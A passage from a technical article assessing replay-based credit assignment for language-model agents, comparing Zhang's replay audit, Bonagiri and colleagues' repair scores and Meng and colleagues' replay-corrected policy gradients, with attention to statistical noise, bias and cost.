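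The ranking was better within a single run. The banks agreed on which of two decisions from the same run had the higher contrast in 103 of the 150 pairs that were tied in neither bank. Another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank. The overall Spearman correlation has a wide 95% interval, from 0.13 to 0.52. In this audit, 16 continuations per action were not enough to rank steps reliably, but that doesn't show that replay can't rank them.

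Individual effects were even harder to establish. In the second bank, the bounds on the contrast excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions, two positive and one negative. The median width of the bounds was 0.589. Even if all 80 continuations at a decision fail, Zhang's method gives bounds of about −0.28 and +0.28. The two banks took 28 hours on a powerful GPU, or about ten minutes per decision.

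### True zeros, unresolved zeros and undefined effects

A replay test can fail to find an effect for three reasons, which the configuration example illustrates:

- A **true zero** means that the original action and its replacements have the same average success rate. In variant A, the agent answers correctly with or without the documentation query.
- An **unresolved zero** means that the test found no difference but had too few runs to rule one out. In variant B, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without the documentation query, so the true effect is 0.1. Three runs without the query will all succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, and the measured effect will then be zero.
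- An **undefined effect** means that the tester had no comparison to make, for instance because the agent always queries the documentation first and never proposes anything else.

A step can have exactly zero effect on the success rate even though the agent used it, as it used the documentation in variant A. Sampling also can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. It can only show that the effect is probably smaller than some limit, and small limits take many runs. For example, it takes 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

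Most of the zeros in Zhang's data are unresolved. An earlier collection covered 1,768 decisions with only three continuations per action. In it, 69.5% of the contrasts were exactly zero, and at 1,184 decisions all 15 continuations failed. Three failures after the original action rule out only success rates above 63%, because an action that succeeds 63% of the time fails three times in a row about 5% of the time. The larger banks retested 105 of the decisions with zero contrasts. In the second bank, 31 of these had nonzero contrasts, but none had bounds that excluded zero.

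The zeros in this collection also have little to do with backups. If a backup always rescued the agent, every continuation would succeed, and this happened at only 20 decisions. At the other 1,184 decisions where all the outcomes were the same, every continuation failed. A step can have zero contrast because the agent doesn't need it or because the agent can't finish the task even with it, and the success rates distinguish the two cases.

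A contrast other than zero can be noise too. With three continuations per action, the contrast is

(5s − M) / 12

where s is the number of successes after the original action and M is the number after all five actions. It can be zero only if M is a multiple of 5. If 4 of the 15 continuations succeed, for example, the contrast can't be zero even when all five actions are equally good.

Zhang's original abstract, from August 2026, described causal contribution as sparse because 540 decisions (30.5%) had a measurable effect. In the revised paper, Zhang calculates that 509 of these had to have a nonzero contrast, given the number of successes. If the successes had fallen on the five actions at random, about 537 decisions would have had a nonzero contrast. So the 30.5% comes almost entirely from the number of continuations, and Zhang no longer treats it as a measure of how many steps matter.

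The August abstract also gave the share of decisions with "no policy-supported counterfactual", which was 13.1% for Qwen and 26.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The revision keeps both figures, based on 2,034 and 1,082 decisions respectively, but describes them more narrowly as the share of decisions at which the model did not produce four distinct valid alternatives within a sampling limit (300 draws for Qwen). Some of these decisions may have had three usable alternatives, so the figures don't show how often the agent had no other option.

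Zhang leaves these effects undefined and excludes them from the results instead of counting them as zeros. This is right, but it makes the remaining sample less representative. Qwen's average confidence in its action was higher at the excluded decisions than at the others. The audit therefore covers fewer of the steps that an agent takes almost automatically, including any that are essential to the task.

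The noise also limits how well replay can check other credit methods. Using the three-continuation data, Zhang tested one score based on the probability the model assigned to the action when given the outcome, and another from a language-model judge. Their median rank correlations with the replay contrast were 0.019 and 0.114, respectively. Zhang concluded in the August abstract that none of the tested signals did better than chance, but reports a modest but detectable association for the judge in the revision. Noise in the replay data may partly explain the weak correlations. In one of Zhang's simulations, the true correlation averaged about 0.25 but the measured one averaged 0.13.

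### Any correction that rescues the run

Bonagiri and colleagues want to find where a failed run could be put right. For every step before the final answer, a language model reads the step, what came before it and feedback about the failure, then writes K small corrections. The system substitutes each correction and works out the rest of the run again. The step's responsibility score is

max over k of 1[the run succeeds with correction k]

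where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single success is therefore enough, however many other corrections fail.

This test finds steps where a repair is possible, but those may not be the steps that went wrong. Suppose an agent plans to look up the timeout in the documentation, finds "30,000 milliseconds" and reports 30,000 seconds. The mistake is in the conversion, but the run could also succeed if a correction to the plan added a reminder to convert the units. The plan and the conversion step therefore both get a score of 1, even though the plan was sound.

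The score can therefore mark many steps in the same run. In a test with five corrections per step on GSM8K, 615 of 825 steps had at least two successful corrections, or more than six steps per repaired run on average. Bonagiri and colleagues report that with their usual three corrections per step, a large fraction of failed runs had only one to three responsible steps. The score can also miss mistakes. If two separate mistakes are each enough to spoil the run, and no correction to one step fixes the other, the score marks neither step.

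The number of corrections matters because a maximum can only rise as K grows. If each correction succeeds independently with probability r, the probability of marking the step is

1 − (1 − r)^K

With r = 0.2, the chance that at least one correction succeeds is 20% with one correction, 49% with three and 67% with five. The average success rate over the same corrections would stay around 20%. Bonagiri and colleagues chose three corrections (K = 3) because the repair rate improved little beyond that.

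A rerun can also succeed after a useless correction. If the agent would succeed on 20% of second attempts anyway, three reruns, each with an edit that changes nothing important, will produce at least one success about half the time. The responsibility score does not account for this because it includes no comparison with unedited reruns.

Overall, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

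| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | Questions needing web search | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions needing web search | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

Only the MBPP results come from executing the corrected run and checking it with the benchmark's tests. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome, so 354 of the 555 repairs did not come from replay in the strict sense. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two search benchmarks by hand. Excluding unclear cases, they found 91% of the SealQA repairs and 86% of the MedBrowseComp repairs valid.

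The model that wrote the corrections also saw the correct answer but was told not to use it directly. In paired tests without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. It did not fall on the other two benchmarks. On the search tasks, some corrections therefore seem to depend on information the agent did not have when it made the decision.

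On GSM8K, the agent solved 75.0% of the problems when it had to write its work as a series of labelled steps. Repair raised this to 88.1%, the same score the model got when it simply answered in one attempt. Many of the repaired failures may therefore have come from the required format rather than from a mistake in a particular step.

Zhang's audit also tested whether changing one action could rescue a failed run. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang selected one decision and used the first bank to choose the alternative with the most successes. Zhang then measured that alternative's success rate in the second bank, so that lucky successes in the first wouldn't inflate the result. At the decisions where the agent had been least confident, the chosen alternatives succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the agent repeated its original action. At randomly selected decisions, the chosen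 alternatives succeeded 6.9% of the time. Changing an action did rescue some runs, but the 3.3-point difference between the two ways of selecting a decision could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that low confidence identified a better place to intervene.

### An alternative chosen without seeing the action

Meng and colleagues use replay to train agents that answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and verifying claims. A run earns a reward of 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting evidence are correct. To test a decision, they restore the state twice, execute the agent's action once and an alternative once, and subtract the alternative's outcome from that of the agent's action. The alternative comes from a separate proposal model that is given the history but not the agent's action.

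This restriction matters because of how the policy gradient works. The policy gradient is the change in the model's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. To estimate it, the training algorithm takes the direction that makes each action more probable, multiplies it by the action's credit and averages the results. For a fixed history, the directions average to zero:

Σ π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) = ∇ Σ π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

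The sums run over all actions, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Subtracting the same reference value from every action's credit therefore has no effect on the average gradient. Meng and colleagues prove that this remains true with their replay estimates, and that a reference B(h, a) which looks at the chosen action adds an extra term:

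−E[Σ B(h, a) ∇log π(a | h)]

where this sum runs over the steps of the run. Their counterexample has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action. If the agent chooses 1 with probability p, the correct gradient with respect to the model's score for that action is p(1 − p), which makes the better action more likely. But if the reference value is a copy of the chosen action, the credit is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

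A more natural reference can also distort training. In the earlier example, the agent chooses actions x, y and z with probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, where y is the best and z the worst. If the policy gives each action a separate numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities, the correct gradient raises the score of y. But if the reference comes from a redraw that excludes the chosen action, y has a credit of +0.163, slightly below the policy's average credit of +0.167, so training lowers its score. The four alternatives in Zhang's audit also exclude the original action, so training on that contrast could cause a similar distortion, although Zhang uses it only for measurement.

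In Meng and colleagues' experiments, a reference that depended on the action lowered the final result on MuSiQue, one of their question sets, from 36.8% to 35.3%. So the bias reduced the benefit of training there but didn't eliminate it.

Replaying every decision would take too much computation, so the system predicts the credit of each one and replays a random selection. The estimate is

credit = d + (S / q)(D − d)

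where d is the prediction, D is the difference between the two replayed outcomes, q is the probability of selecting the decision, and S is 1 if it is selected and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the replayed difference is always 1 and the system selects one such decision in ten. A selected decision gets a credit of 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the others get 0.2. The average is 0.1 × 8.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1, which is correct, although no single decision gets the right credit.

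To test the estimates, Meng and colleagues built EvidenceSwitch, a small artificial environment with 2,000 decision points. Each has three possible actions, followed by three more choices among three options. There are only 27 ways to continue after each action, so a program can calculate the exact credit. The researchers repeated the random selection of replays 256 times and compared the average estimates with the exact values:

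| Method | Typical error in credit | Correct sign | Relative error in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.116 | 83.6% | 0.098 |
| Corrected, equal selection probabilities | 0.065 | 95.3% | 0.073 |
| Corrected, more replays where they should matter most | 0.067 | 94.4% | 0.068 |

Replay removed most of the prediction's systematic error. Varying the selection probabilities reduced the gradient error, which measures how far an update is from the correct one, but slightly increased the average error in credit. A simpler estimator with an obvious bias had the lowest gradient error, at 0.056, so unbiased credit doesn't guarantee the most accurate update.

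The first two columns show averages over 256 repetitions, but a training update uses only one repetition. In a separate sample of 16,000 decisions, the corrected credits had a variance of 1.9. True credit must lie between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. The largest 1% of the contributions to the update made up 26% of the total size of all contributions.

The method still improved the trained agents. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions whose answers require facts from several passages. The table shows how often the agent gave both the right answer and the right evidence:

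| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only, no replay | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same access to replay, no correction of predictions | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3, adapted to one agent | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| Meng and colleagues' method | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The gains over the baseline with the same access to replay were 4.19 and 3.86 points, and they appeared in all eight pairs of training runs on each benchmark. The lead over C3, the resampling method described earlier, was only 0.89 points on each benchmark, and C3 was slightly ahead on a third. When Meng and colleagues gave two updating rules identical data for a single update, the corrected credits led by 0.12 and 0.36 points. Both differences could be due to chance, so the evidence that this kind of credit helps comes from whole training runs.

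### Backups, hidden state and cost

Backups remain a problem in live replay, which may even make it worse. An agent with a working environment can run the code query in variant B and get a real result, whereas in an edited transcript it may have no way to recover. The replay then correctly shows that losing the documentation query lowers the success rate by only 0.1. Replay does leave more evidence than a plain ablation, because the tester can see the successful code queries in the new runs, but the score doesn't include them.

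Meng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They separated questions with one route to the evidence from questions with redundant routes, and measured the gain over the baseline with the same access to replay:

| Evidence | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | +5.05 | +4.35 | +2.98 |
| Redundant routes | +2.80 | +1.74 | +0.41 |

The gains were smaller on questions with redundant routes, and on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA they could be due to chance. A poor search often doesn't affect the outcome when a second route is available, so replay provides little signal for improving the search. But the baseline also did better on these questions, which left less room for improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

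Joint tests can tell duplicate steps from irrelevant ones, but they take a lot of GPU time with live replay. At the ALFWorld audit's rate of about ten GPU minutes per decision, testing all 1,225 pairs of steps in a 50-step run would take about 200 GPU hours.

Replay also requires the tester to restore everything that affects the future, including parts of the environment that the agent can't see. For example, a search service may count requests and reject the hundredth. If the tester doesn't restore that count, the replayed action may fail for a reason unrelated to its value. Using a local service built for the experiment, Meng and colleagues compared the saved and restored states, including hidden counters and the next observation, and found no mismatch in almost 40,000 restorations. A tester usually can't rewind a live website, and can't undo an email that the agent has sent.

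Meng and colleagues prove that if imperfect restoration makes the replayed futures differ from the intended ones by at most δ in total variation distance, the measured credit can be wrong by up to 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the error could reach 0.1, as large as the whole effect of the documentation query in variant B.

Their selective replay used about twice as much computation as training on the final reward alone, for the same number of original training runs. The adaptive rule for selecting decisions did not always help. At the largest amount of computation they compared on MuSiQue, agents trained with the adaptive rule scored 36.8%, while those trained with equal selection probabilities scored 39.5%, although results varied a lot between training runs.

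Replay credit also becomes outdated as training changes the agent that finishes the runs. Meng and colleagues measured how much the credit for the same action changed between updates. The average change was 0.01 after one ordinary update and 0.07 after eight updates at twice the step size, which is most of the 0.1 at stake in variant B.
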